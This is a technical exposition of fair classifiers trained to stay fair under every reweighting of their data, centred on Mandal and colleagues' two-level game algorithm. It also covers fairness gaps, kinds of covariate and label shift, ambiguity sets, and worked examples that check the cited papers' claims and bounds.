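# Fair classifiers trained to withstand reweighted data, and whether their guarantees hold when covariates shift

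## Fair classification, reweighted data and changes of population

Fair classification is the area of machine learning that studies yes-or-no decisions about people and how those decisions affect different groups. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan, a defendant will reoffend or a patient will fall ill. It takes in facts about a person, called covariates, and returns 1 ("accept") or 0 ("reject"). "Accept" means any positive prediction, whether or not it is good for the person. Researchers call a classifier fair when a chosen statistic of its decisions is nearly equal across protected groups, such as men and women.

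Most methods check that statistic on the training data, or on held-out data from the same place. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) sought a classifier that is fair both on the training data and on every version of it made by counting some people more and others less. This is appealing because a bank, for example, rarely applies a classifier to exactly the population that supplied its records. If reweighted records can represent the populations the classifier will be used on, then a classifier that is fair under every reweighting should also be fair in use.

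How well reweighted data represents a new population depends on what has changed. If women go from 30 to 50 percent of loan applicants, but the women who apply are otherwise the same sort of people as before, giving more weight to each woman in the old records reproduces the new population. If the share of women stays the same but the women who apply are younger and poorer than before, the change is within a group, and it is much less clear how well a guarantee about reweighted data holds.

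### Three gaps

Write $x$ for the covariates, $a$ for the protected group, $y$ for the true label (1 if the applicant would repay) and $h$ for the classifier's decision. The acceptance rate of a group is the share of its members with $h=1$. The demographic parity gap is the largest difference in acceptance rate between any two groups:

$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = \max_{a,a'} \left| P(h=1 \mid a) - P(h=1 \mid a') \right|$$

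A classifier that accepts 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another has a demographic parity gap of 0.4. The usual complaint about this measure is that it ignores the true labels. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, note that a model could satisfy demographic parity by accepting members of the disadvantaged group at random.

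The alternatives compare only people who share a true label. A group's true positive rate is the share accepted among those with $y=1$, and its false positive rate is the share accepted among those with $y=0$. The equal opportunity gap is the largest difference in true positive rates:

$$\Delta_{\text{EOp}} = \max_{a,a'} \left| P(h=1 \mid y=1, a) - P(h=1 \mid y=1, a') \right|$$

Equalized odds adds the same comparison for $y=0$, so it requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Both criteria depend on the labels. If the label is "arrested again" and the police watch one group more closely, the labels reflect that difference in policing, and equalizing true positive rates does not correct for it.

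Papers differ in how they reduce equalized odds to a single number. Mandal and colleagues average the true positive gap and the false positive gap, while Barrainkua and colleagues require each gap to stay within a tolerance. An average of 0.05 can mean a gap of 0.10 in true positive rates and none in false positive rates, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

All of these carry over to weighted data. Give training example $i$ a weight $w_i \geq 0$, with the weights summing to 1. Let $G_a$ be the set of examples that belong to group $a$, and $h_i$ the decision on example $i$. The weighted acceptance rate of group $a$ is the accepted weight in the group divided by all the weight in the group:

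$$R_w(a) = \frac{\sum_{i \in G_a} w_i h_i}{\sum_{i \in G_a} w_i}$$

The weighted parity gap is the largest difference between two such rates. For true positive rates, both sums include only examples with $y_i=1$; for false positive rates, only those with $y_i=0$. Equal weights of $1/n$ give the ordinary gaps. Because the denominator is the group's total weight, multiplying every weight in a group by the same number does not change the group's rate. Reweighting changes the rate only if it changes the proportion of the group's weight on accepted people.

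Reweighting the data can open a gap between two groups' acceptance rates. In an example with eight people, four in each group, a classifier accepts two people from each group. With equal weights of 0.125, both acceptance rates are 0.5 and the gap is zero. The weight then rises to 0.15 for the two accepted people in group 1 and the two rejected people in group 2, and falls to 0.10 for the other four, so the weights still sum to 1. Group 1's acceptance rate becomes 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, and group 2's becomes 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. Changing each weight by a fifth has raised the gap from 0 to 0.2.

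### Fair in training, unfair in use

Mandal and colleagues open their paper with a full-sized case. They used COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published, with race as the protected group and reoffending as the label. They took an existing fairness method, optimized pre-processing, which alters the training data before an ordinary learning algorithm sees it. On the data as collected, the resulting classifier had a parity gap of at most 0.02. On a reweighted version of the same data its gap was at least 0.2. (Their introduction describes demographic parity as a difference in "accuracy", but their formula compares acceptance rates, as above.)

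The distribution of each feature, taken one at a time, looked almost the same in the two versions. The eight-person example shows how this can happen. Each group carries half the weight and the overall share of accepted people is 0.5, both before and after the reweighting. Only the pairing of group with decision changes, and the parity gap depends on that pairing. Someone who compared the two data sets column by column would therefore miss the change.

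The case shows that such a reweighting exists, but not that anyone is likely to encounter one, since the researchers used linear programs to search for weights that would cause failures. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) considered a change that nobody designed. It applied a classifier trained on 2014 income and demographic records for US states to 2018 records, to illustrate how parity violations may grow and accuracy may fall over four years. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) sampled a German data set so that the people in the training and test sets differed by a controlled amount. They tried two methods that correct the difference in true positive rates between men and women only on the training data. On the test data, this difference tended to widen as the two samples became less alike.

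Some of the movement in fairness measures is sampling noise, though. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) drew 1,000 people at a time from standard data sets, 10,000 times, and recomputed the fairness measures on each draw. The results varied widely even though the population hadn't changed, both when they retrained the classifier every time and when they trained it once and only repeated the measurement. So a gap that was 0.02 in training and is 0.06 a year later may reflect a different population or just sampling noise.

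### What can change in a population

A population, for these purposes, is a joint distribution over covariates, group and label. It factors as

$$P(x,a,y) = P(a)\,P(x \mid a)\,P(y \mid x,a)$$

which reads: how large each group is, what its members are like, and how likely a positive label is for a person of a given kind. Call the population behind the training data the source and the population the classifier meets in use the target. The kinds of shift differ in which factor moves between them.

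In a group-proportion shift, only $P(a)$ changes, while the distribution of covariates and labels within each group stays the same. Much of the literature calls this demographic shift.

In a within-group covariate shift, $P(x \mid a)$ changes for at least one group, while $P(y \mid x,a)$ stays the same. For example, the women who apply for loans may be younger than before, while a woman of a given age and income is still as likely to repay. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) singles out the case in which only one group's covariate distribution changes, and calls it asymmetric covariate shift. It arises when the training data cover one group well but only part of the other group's range.

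Label shift needs the factors in a different order, $P(a)\,P(y \mid a)\,P(x \mid y,a)$, where $P(y \mid a)$ changes and $P(x \mid y,a)$ does not. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common in one demographic group while its symptoms stay the same among those who have it. Classical label shift holds $P(x \mid y)$ fixed without regard to group, whereas the paper's version lets each group's prevalence change by its own amount.

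For label shift the effect on fairness is fully worked out, and it depends on the measure. True and false positive rates are computed among people with a known $y$ and $a$, and the covariates of those people have not changed, so both rates stay put and equalized odds carries over exactly. Acceptance rates do not stay put. If $\pi_a$ is the share of group $a$ with a positive label, then

$$P(h=1 \mid a) = \pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a$$

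Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. If 30 percent of each group has the disease, the acceptance rate is 0.34 in both. If the disease rises to 50 percent in one group, that group's acceptance rate rises to 0.50. The parity gap grows from 0 to 0.16, while the equalized odds gap remains zero. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier can satisfy parity both before and after prevalence changes only if it is uninformative or if the changes in the two groups happen to have one exact ratio.

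The table compares the shifts. Its last column gives the density ratio, which measures how common a kind of person is in the target relative to the source. The subscripts $S$ and $T$ stand for source and target.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-proportion | $P(a)$ | $P(x,y \mid a)$ | $P_T(a)/P_S(a)$ |
| Within-group covariate | $P(x \mid a)$ | $P(a)$ and $P(y \mid x,a)$ | $P_T(x \mid a)/P_S(x \mid a)$ |
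| Label, within groups | $P(y \mid a)$ | $P(a)$ and $P(x \mid y,a)$ | $P_T(y \mid a)/P_S(y \mid a)$ |
| Concept | $P(y \mid x,a)$ | $P(x,a)$ | $P_T(y \mid x,a)/P_S(y \mid x,a)$ |

These are pure types. Barrainkua and colleagues say that most real shifts are compounds of several.

Telling a covariate shift from a label shift is also harder than it looks in the table. Unlabeled covariates from the target can sometimes rule out label shift, but they can never rule out covariate shift. Under label shift, $P(x \mid a)$ must be a mixture of $P(x \mid y=1,a)$ and $P(x \mid y=0,a)$ weighted by the prevalence in the target, whereas under covariate shift it can be anything.

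### The density ratio as a weight

The density ratio connects shifts to reweighting. Write $r$ for it. For any quantity $f$ that one can compute for a person,

$$\mathbb{E}_T[f] = \mathbb{E}_S[\,r\,f\,]$$

so averaging over source data with weights proportional to $r$ estimates the average over the target. Put those weights into the formula for $R_w(a)$ and the result is an estimate of the acceptance rate the group will have in the target. When women go from 30 to 50 percent of applicants, each woman in the records gets a relative weight of 0.5/0.3, about 1.67, and each man 0.5/0.7, about 0.71. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use weights of exactly this form to simulate changes in group size without collecting new data.

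Reweighting works only if the source contains every kind of person the target contains; if nobody over seventy is in the records, no weight can add them. Even then, a few very large weights can make the estimate useless. Rezaei and colleagues require the average of the ratio over the target to be finite. Their example of a mild-looking shift that breaks this condition is two bell curves of equal width with slightly different centres. The example is mistaken, because for centres $d$ standard deviations apart the average is $e^{d^2}$, which is finite. Their concern is still sound, because the average grows quickly, from 2.7 at one standard deviation to about 55 at two. At two standard deviations, a thousand weighted records carry roughly as much information as 18 unweighted ones.

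### When the group is one of the covariates

The term "covariate shift" causes confusion in this literature because papers define it differently. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, requires only that $P(x)$ differ between source and target, which is true of nearly any change. Barrainkua and colleagues also require $P(y \mid x,a)$ to stay the same.

Rezaei and colleagues count the group among the covariates. Their source distribution is $P_S(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a)$ and their target is $P_T(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a)$, with the same $P(y \mid x,a)$ in both. Under this definition, a shift in group proportions is a covariate shift, because if $P(x,y \mid a)$ stays fixed, so does $P(y \mid x,a)$, and only the distribution of $(x,a)$ changes. Their example is a loan market with fewer female applicants in one area than in another. A method that copes only with changes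 in group proportions therefore already handles part of covariate shift in their sense, so asking simply whether a method "handles covariate shift" is not useful. The part still in doubt is a change in $P(x \mid a)$.

Leaving the group out causes the opposite problem. Many classifiers may not use it, for legal reasons among others, and it is then natural to state the assumption in terms of $x$ alone, as $P(y \mid x)$ staying the same. But

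$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,a)$$

and the first factor in the sum depends on how large the groups are. Take applicants with some particular income and work history, a profile equally common in both groups, and say that 60 percent of them repay in group 1 and 40 percent in group 2. When the groups are the same size, $P(y=1 \mid x)$ is 0.5. When group 1 grows to 80 percent of the population it is 0.56. Nobody's behaviour has changed and nobody's covariates have changed, yet in terms of $x$ alone this is no covariate shift. It would be one if the label did not depend on the group once $x$ is known, or if $x$ gave the group away. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the general point with an example in which dropping some components of the covariates destroys the covariate shift property.

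Even when the group $a$ is included, $P(y \mid x,a)$ may change because other relevant variables are missing. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) considers predicting reoffending from the type of crime. Income and location also affect the outcome, so if they are not recorded, the chance of reoffending for a given type of crime will probably differ between racial groups. By the same reasoning, it can differ from year to year within a group if incomes change. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in $P(y \mid x)$ as prevalent in tabular data, such as the records of lenders and courts, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. A fixed $P(y \mid x)$ is much more plausible in image recognition, since a picture of a dog shows a dog wherever it was taken. Most fairness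 data sets are tabular, so guarantees that hold only while $P(y \mid x,a)$ stays fixed depend on an assumption that may well be false in the cases people care about.

### Families of distributions

When the target is unknown, there is no single density ratio to use. Distributionally robust optimization gets round this by preparing for many targets at once. One chooses a family of distributions $\mathcal{U}$, the ambiguity set, and trains the classifier whose worst loss over the family is as small as possible:

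$$\min_h \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}(h)]$$

A fair version also requires the chosen gap to stay below a tolerance for every $Q$ in $\mathcal{U}$. The guarantee covers only the members of $\mathcal{U}$, so the choice of set determines most of what can go wrong. Four kinds of set matter here.

**Point reweighting** gives every training example its own weight. The free version allows any non-negative weights that sum to 1, even if all the weight falls on two people. Mandal and colleagues state their theory for this set of weights and train a learner against an adversary that searches for the worst-case weights. To measure robustness in their experiments, they use a bounded version, in which each weight lies between $(1-\varepsilon)/n$ and $(1+\varepsilon)/n$ and each group's total weight stays at its original value. The eight-person example is a bounded reweighting with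 $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

**Mixture sets** are far smaller. The distributions $P_1, \dots, P_K$ are fixed and only their shares $\lambda_k$ vary, so each member has the form $\sum_k \lambda_k P_k$. If the components are the protected groups, the members are exactly the group-proportion shifts. Taturyan and colleagues point out that Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, works on this set. The components can also be data sources, such as hospitals or banks that contribute records to a shared model.

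**Covariate-only weights** fall between these. They depend only on a person's covariates, so two people with the same covariates get the same weight even if one repaid and the other defaulted. Duchi and colleagues' set contains every subpopulation that can be selected by covariates and makes up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the whole population, which amounts to capping the density ratio at $1/\alpha_0$. *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) builds the weight as a sum of smooth bumps over the covariate space, each with a bounded height, and applies it to both the loss and the fairness constraint.

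**Transport balls** do not use weights. They are defined using a cost for changing one person's features into another's. The Wasserstein distance between two populations is roughly the smallest average cost of turning one into the other, and the ball contains every population within a chosen distance of the training data. These populations can therefore include feature values that appear nowhere in the records. Ehyaei and colleagues set the cost of changing anyone's group or label to infinity. They show that every population in the resulting ball has the same number of people in each combination of group and label as the original, so only the features can differ.

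The next table gives what each set allows. For covariate-only weights it assumes that the group is one of the covariates.

| Ambiguity set | Group sizes change | Make-up within a group changes | $P(y \mid x,a)$ changes | New feature values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free point reweighting | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bounded point reweighting, group totals fixed | no | a little | a little | no |
| Mixture of groups | yes | no | no | no |
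| Mixture of data sources | as far as sources differ | as far as sources differ | as far as sources differ | no |
| Covariate-only weights | yes | yes | no | no |
| Transport ball, group and label fixed | no | yes | yes | yes |

Free point reweighting includes every mixture of the groups or sources in the data, since a mixture gives everyone from the same component the same weight. It also includes every reweighting that depends only on covariates. Mixtures of groups belong to this covariate-only family if the group is a covariate and any cap on the weights is loose enough. Mixtures of data sources belong to it only if $P(y \mid x,a)$ is the same in every source, because otherwise changing the sources' shares changes $P(y \mid x,a)$ in the mixture.

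Du and colleagues describe earlier methods that guard against the worst client or group as special cases of their own framework. This is correct if each person can be given an arbitrary weight, but if the weights are smooth functions of the covariates, it is correct only when a person's client or group can be identified from the covariates.

Bounded reweighting covers only limited changes of population. Going from two equal groups to a 60/40 split takes weights of 1.2 and 0.8 times the uniform weight, the most that $\varepsilon = 0.2$ permits, and an 80/20 split needs $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The version that Mandal and colleagues use for measurement holds the group totals fixed, so it includes no change in group proportions at any $\varepsilon$.

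The distinction between point reweighting and covariate-only reweighting can disappear in a training set. In a population, many people share the same covariates but have different labels. A weight that depends on $y$, unlike one that depends only on $x$ and $a$, can therefore single out people who defaulted when their covariates made default unlikely, so the worst case partly reflects chance. Duchi and colleagues show that the worst-case loss over joint reweightings of covariates and labels is never lower than over covariate-only reweightings, and they consider it frequently too conservative. But in a training file with a hundred columns, nearly every row is unique. An unrestricted function of the covariates can then give every row any weight, and the two sets of weights coincide. Keeping them distinct requires restricting the function, which is why Du and colleagues use smooth bumps and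 Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss varies smoothly with $x$.

Transport balls do not fit into the ordering because they include populations that no reweighting can produce but, in the form that Ehyaei and colleagues use, exclude every change in group size or prevalence. They also allow more than pure covariate shift, although Duchi and colleagues group balls of this type with shifts in the covariates. Moving a person to new features while keeping the old label changes $P(y \mid x,a)$, the mix of labels at those features.

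A larger set covers more shifts but gives a looser bound. Taturyan and colleagues quantify this for another kind of set, a Kullback–Leibler ball, which limits the total divergence from the source rather than each weight separately. With two equal groups, a ball that covers every split from 10/90 to 90/10 needs a radius of about 0.37. That ball also includes populations in which covariates and labels within the groups have changed considerably. A bound on the worst of these populations also holds for the group-proportion shifts, but it may be too loose to be informative. Their argument concerns losses over that ball, but the same objection applies more strongly to free point reweighting, which has no radius.

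### A population of four cells

A very small population makes it possible to check claims about these sets by hand. It has two groups of equal size and a single covariate, the stratum, which is either upper or lower. Half of each group is in each stratum. The chance of a positive label is 0.8 in the upper stratum and 0.2 in the lower, whichever group a person belongs to. The classifier accepts everyone in the upper stratum and nobody else. For a thousand people:

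| Group | Stratum | People | With $y=1$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | upper | 250 | 200 | accept |
| 0 | lower | 250 | 50 | reject |
| 1 | upper | 250 | 200 | accept |
| 1 | lower | 250 | 50 | reject |

Each group has 500 members, of whom the classifier accepts 250, so both acceptance rates are 0.5. Each group has 250 members with a positive label, of whom 200 are in the upper stratum, so both true positive rates are 0.8. Of the 250 with a negative label, 50 are in the upper stratum, so both false positive rates are 0.2. The gap between the groups is therefore zero on all three measures. The classifier is right for 80 percent of people, and no classifier that uses only group and stratum can do better, because this one follows the most accurate rule, which is to accept exactly those people whose chance of a positive label exceeds one half.

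The example is designed to satisfy the assumptions. The label depends on the stratum and not on the group, so $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y \mid x,a)$ are equal, and leaving the group out causes no difficulty. All four combinations of stratum and group are well represented in the source, so a target with the same two strata cannot contain a kind of person the source lacks. The classifier is perfectly fair, and this fairness does not reduce accuracy. Its weakness is that it accepts everyone in one stratum, so each group's acceptance rate depends on the share of its members in that stratum.

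## Training a classifier to be fair under every reweighting of its data

In the four-cell population, giving more weight to group 0's upper stratum and group 1's lower stratum immediately creates a gap. Mandal and colleagues include such reweightings in the training problem. They look for the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss among those whose gap stays small under every set of weights.

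Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of all weight vectors, non-negative and summing to 1, and let $\Delta^w(h)$ be the weighted parity gap of classifier $h$ under weights $w$. Write $\tau$ for the largest gap one is willing to tolerate. (The paper uses $\varepsilon$ both for this tolerance and for the limit on the weights in its experiments.) From a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers, such as all linear rules, the fairness requirement keeps

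$$\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{W}} = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \Delta^w(h) \leq \tau \ \text{ for every } w \in \mathcal{W}\}$$

and the training problem is

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{W}}} \ \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, \ell(h_i, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

The weights that maximize the loss are generally not the ones that maximize the gap. The loss is largest when the weight is on misclassified people, while the gap is largest when the weight is on accepted people in one group and rejected people in another, whether or not those decisions were correct. The method therefore has two nested parts, an outer one for the loss and an inner one for fairness.

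The algorithm outputs a randomized classifier, a list of ordinary classifiers from which the program draws one at random for each decision. The paper defines the gap of such a list as the average of its classifiers' gaps, but the paper's algorithm and proofs bound the gap between the groups' acceptance rates averaged over the list, which can be much smaller. For example, a list might contain one classifier that accepts everyone in group 1 and no one in group 2, and another that does the reverse. Each has a gap of 1, so the average gap is 1. But everyone's chance of acceptance is one half, so the gap between the average rates is 0. The guarantees below concern the gap between average rates.

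### Fair classification as a game

The inner part extends an idea from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues' *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). They wanted to train a fair classifier using any existing learning algorithm, without rewriting it. Their constraints apply only to the data as collected, so few are needed. Demographic parity between two groups takes four inequalities, two per group, to keep each group's acceptance rate close to the overall rate.

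They attach a price $\lambda_k \geq 0$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. If $v_k(h)$ is the amount by which classifier $h$ violates constraint $k$, the total cost is

$$L(h,\lambda) = \text{error}(h) + \sum_k \lambda_k v_k(h)$$

Training is then a zero-sum game over this objective between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a classifier to minimize the objective, and the adversary sets nonnegative multipliers on the constraints to maximize it, with the multipliers summing to at most $B$. The adversary's best response is to put all of $B$ on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if the classifier violates none.

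The learner's problem is easy because, once the penalties are fixed, the total loss is a sum over people. Each person has one loss if accepted and another if rejected, and finding the classifier with the lowest total is called cost-sensitive classification. Ordinary software can do this by labeling each person with the decision that has the lower loss, weighting the person by the difference between the two losses, and training as usual. Group membership affects only the losses, so the finished classifier doesn't need it as an input.

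The two players take turns. Agarwal and colleagues have the adversary adjust its prices gradually while the learner gives its best reply each time. The average of the learner's classifiers approaches an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its play. If neither can gain more than $\nu$, the error is at most $2\nu$ above that of the best classifier satisfying the constraints, and no constraint is exceeded by more than $(1+2\nu)/B$, apart from sampling error. The number of rounds needed is at most

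$$\frac{4\rho^2 B^2 \log(K+1)}{\nu^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of constraints and $\rho$ is the most by which any classifier can violate one. For parity between two groups, with $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1$, this comes to about 260,000 rounds. Bounds of this kind cover the worst case, and such methods often do well much sooner.

In experiments on four data sets of 7,918 to 60,420 examples, the method matched or beat the older methods tested, and almost all the methods reduced disparities without much loss of accuracy. But this is only the ordinary kind of fairness, because the constraints don't limit disparities once the weights change.

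### The outer game: weights that raise the loss

The outer part of Mandal and colleagues' method is also a game, this time with an adversary who picks weights. It starts from uniform weights. In each round, the learner returns a classifier that is approximately the best among those in $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{W}}$ for the current weights. The adversary then takes a gradient step:

$$w_t = \Pi_{\mathcal{W}}\big(w_{t-1} + \eta\, (\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n)\big), \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2/T_m}$$

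Here $\ell_i$ is the previous classifier's loss on example $i$, $T_m$ is the number of rounds, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{W}}$ projects the result onto the nearest valid weights. The losses appear because the weighted loss is linear in the weights, so its derivative with respect to $w_i$ is $\ell_i$.

These steps can be very large. Suppose there are 1,280 training examples, the first classifier gets 256 of them wrong, and $T_m = 200$, so that $\eta = 0.1$. Each weight starts at about 0.0008, and the step raises the weights of the 256 misclassified examples to about 0.1008. The projection then subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. This leaves a weight of 1/256 on each misclassified example and zero on the rest, so after one step the learner trains only on the examples it got wrong.

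After $T_m$ rounds the program returns the list of all the classifiers, each with equal probability. Theorem 1 bounds the worst-case loss of this list. Write $V_{\text{list}}$ for that loss and $V^*$ for the lowest worst-case loss of any classifier in $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{W}}$. If the loss is convex in the prediction and the learner's replies are each within $\alpha$ of the best possible,

$$V_{\text{list}} \leq V^* + \alpha + \sqrt{2/T_m}$$

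In the worst case, the list is nearly as good as the best classifier that is fair under every reweighting. The proof first uses the fact that gradient steps have low regret, meaning that over the whole run the adversary does nearly as well as if it had chosen the single most damaging weight vector in advance and kept it. So the worst-case loss of the list can't be much above the average loss during play. That average, in turn, can't be much above the best achievable worst-case loss, because in every round the learner was within $\alpha$ of the best fair reply to that round's weights.

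The argument comes from *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017), which also explains why the answer is a list rather than a single solution. The paper proves that finding a single solution with a good worst case is NP-hard in general, even when it is easy to find the best solution for any fixed mixture of objectives. In a test on corrupted images of handwritten digits, the loss on the worst type of background corruption was 1.31 after 50 rounds, compared with 2.06 for the best baseline. But the adversary in that test chose only four weights, one for each type of corruption, while an adversary reweighting a dataset of people chooses one for each person.

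The number of weights also matters for Theorem 1, whose error term $\sqrt{2/T_m}$ is too small. Chen and colleagues derive it for losses that change by no more than the distance the weights move, but a weighted sum over $n$ people can change up to $\sqrt{n}$ times as fast. With that factor, the standard analysis needs smaller steps and more than 100,000 rounds to reduce the error term to 0.1 for 1,280 examples, while the printed formula gives 200. An easy fix is to use Chen and colleagues' main algorithm, which multiplies each weight by an exponential factor instead of adding to it. Its error term is $\sqrt{2\log n / T_m}$, which reaches 0.1 after about 1,430 rounds.

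### The inner game: one constraint for every weight vector

Each outer round calls the inner part with fixed weights $w^0$ to find the classifier with the lowest loss under $w^0$ among those whose gap is at most $\tau$ under every $w$. This is harder than Agarwal and colleagues' problem because it has infinitely many constraints.

The method first makes the number of weight vectors finite by rounding each weight up to a point on a grid. The first point is $\gamma_1/(2n)$, and each later point is $1+\gamma_1$ times the one before. The rounded weights no longer sum to 1, but this doesn't matter because acceptance rates are ratios. By Lemma 1, a classifier with a gap of at most $\tau - 4\gamma_1$ on all the rounded weight vectors has a gap of at most $\tau$ on all weight vectors.

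The rounded set is still enormous. With 1,280 examples and $\gamma_1 = 0.002$, a value that suits a tolerance of 0.1, each weight has about 7,000 possible levels, so the number of combinations has over 4,900 digits.

As before, there is a price for each constraint, now one for every rounded weight vector $w$ and every ordered pair of groups. The total cost is

$$U(h,\lambda) = \sum_i w^0_i\, \ell(h_i,y_i) + \sum_{w}\sum_{a,a'} \lambda_w^{a,a'}\big(R_w(a) - R_w(a') - \tau + 4\gamma_1\big)$$

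where $R_w(a)$ is the weighted acceptance rate of group $a$, and the prices again add up to at most $B$. Suppose the adversary puts the whole of $B$ on one constraint, which penalizes accepting too many of group $a$ relative to group $a'$ under weights $w$. Then accepting person $i$ carries a surcharge of

$$s_i = \frac{B\,w_i}{\sum_{j \in G_a} w_j} \ \text{ in group } a, \qquad s_i = -\frac{B\,w_i}{\sum_{j \in G_{a'}} w_j} \ \text{ in group } a'$$

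Training therefore penalizes the classifier for accepting people in group $a$ and rewards it for accepting people in group $a'$. Both the penalty and the reward are largest for the people with the most weight.

In the eight-person example, the changed weights gave group 1 an acceptance rate of 0.6 and group 2 a rate of 0.4. With $B = 1$, the surcharge in group 1 is 0.3 for each of the two accepted people and 0.2 for each of the two rejected ones. The subsidy in group 2 is 0.2 for each accepted person and 0.3 for each rejected one. If the loss still uses the original weights, a mistake adds only 0.125, so the learner's best reply is to reject everyone in group 1 and accept everyone in group 2, whatever their labels, provided the class includes that classifier. This replaces a gap of 0.2 with a gap of 1 in the other direction. The method therefore has to average over many rounds for these swings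 to cancel.

### Finding the worst weights

The adversary must find the largest violation among all those constraints without listing them. This is awkward because $R_w(a)$ is a ratio with weights on both sides of the fraction, so the gap is not a linear function of the weights. But if the total weight $\pi_a$ of each group is known, the denominators become constants. What remains is

$$\max_{w \geq 0} \ \frac{1}{\pi_a}\sum_{i \in G_a} w_i h_i - \frac{1}{\pi_{a'}}\sum_{i \in G_{a'}} w_i h_i \quad \text{with group totals } \pi_a, \pi_{a'}, \dots$$

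The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Since the right totals are unknown, the algorithm tries a grid of them, solves a program for each combination of totals and each pair of groups, and keeps the largest result. The number of programs grows as $\log n$ raised to the number of groups. This is far smaller than the number of constraints, but still large. With two groups and the values above, the grid has about 1,500 levels per group and up to 2.4 million combinations before the algorithm discards those whose totals add up to too much.

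For free weights, one can solve this problem without a computer. The best choice is to put all of group $a$'s weight on the member with the highest chance of acceptance, and all of group $a'$'s weight on the member with the lowest. The value is

$$\max_{i \in G_a} h_i - \min_{j \in G_{a'}} h_j$$

and the group totals have dropped out. The grid search is therefore unnecessary for the set of weights in the theory. It becomes useful when there are further limits on the weights, such as a cap on each person's weight, because then the attainable gap can depend on how large the groups are. The formula also shows how strict the requirement is: everyone in one group must have nearly the same chance of acceptance as everyone in the other, which is where the loss of accuracy comes from.

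The huge number of constraints doesn't cause a storage problem either. The adversary sets at most one multiplier above zero in each round, so after $T$ rounds the program has to store at most $T$ of them, and it can compute everyone's penalty from those. Storage is also a reason to reverse the roles in Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, where the adversary moves gradually and keeps a running multiplier for every constraint. The number of rounds would be manageable, since it depends on the logarithm of the number of constraints, and that logarithm is about 11,000 here, but there would be too many multipliers to store. In Mandal and colleagues' algorithm, the adversary gives its best reply each round and the learner moves gradually.

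### A shortcut in the learner's step

The learner's rule is called regularized follow-the-leader. In each round it picks the classifier that would have done best against all the prices so far, after adding a penalty that discourages sudden changes. The penalty is half the sum of the squared acceptance probabilities, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i^2$. Ordinary cost-sensitive software can't handle the squares, so Mandal and colleagues replace them with the probabilities themselves, which are never smaller. The step becomes

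$$h_{t+1} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_i \Big(\eta L_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big) h_i$$

where $L_i$ is the cost of accepting person $i$ minus the cost of rejecting them, including the surcharges.

Taken literally, this rule produces a classifier that never stops rejecting everyone. The algorithm starts by rejecting everyone, which leaves no gap, so all penalties on the gap are zero. The extra term adds 1/2 to the objective for every person the classifier accepts. In the next round, accepting someone who would repay lowers the objective by $\eta$ times that person's weight. With uniform weights on 1,280 people and $\eta$ no larger than 1, that reduction is at most 0.0008, which is less than the 0.5 added. Rejecting everyone therefore minimizes the objective again, in this round and every later one.

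Part of the problem is an algebra error. The derivation requires the loss to accumulate over the rounds, but the printed formula sums only the penalties and counts the loss once. Even if the loss accumulated, the reduction in loss would take 640 rounds to match the penalty at $\eta = 1$. The code behind the experiments presumably scales the weights or the penalty differently, because the method's reported gaps grow with stronger reweighting, whereas a classifier that rejects everyone has a gap of zero under any weights.

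### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Theorem 2 concerns the randomized classifier $\hat h$ that the inner part returns. After a number of rounds $T$ of order $n/\tau^2$, it promises both

$$\sum_i w_i^0\, \ell(\hat h_i, y_i) \leq \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_i w_i^0\, \ell(h_i,y_i) + O(\tau) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta^w(\hat h) \leq 2\tau \ \text{ for every } w$$

So for any weights, the loss should be close to the minimum and the gap should be at most twice the tolerance. Every classifier that the outer part collects comes from this procedure, and averaging their acceptance rates can't widen the gap, so the fairness bound also holds for the final list.

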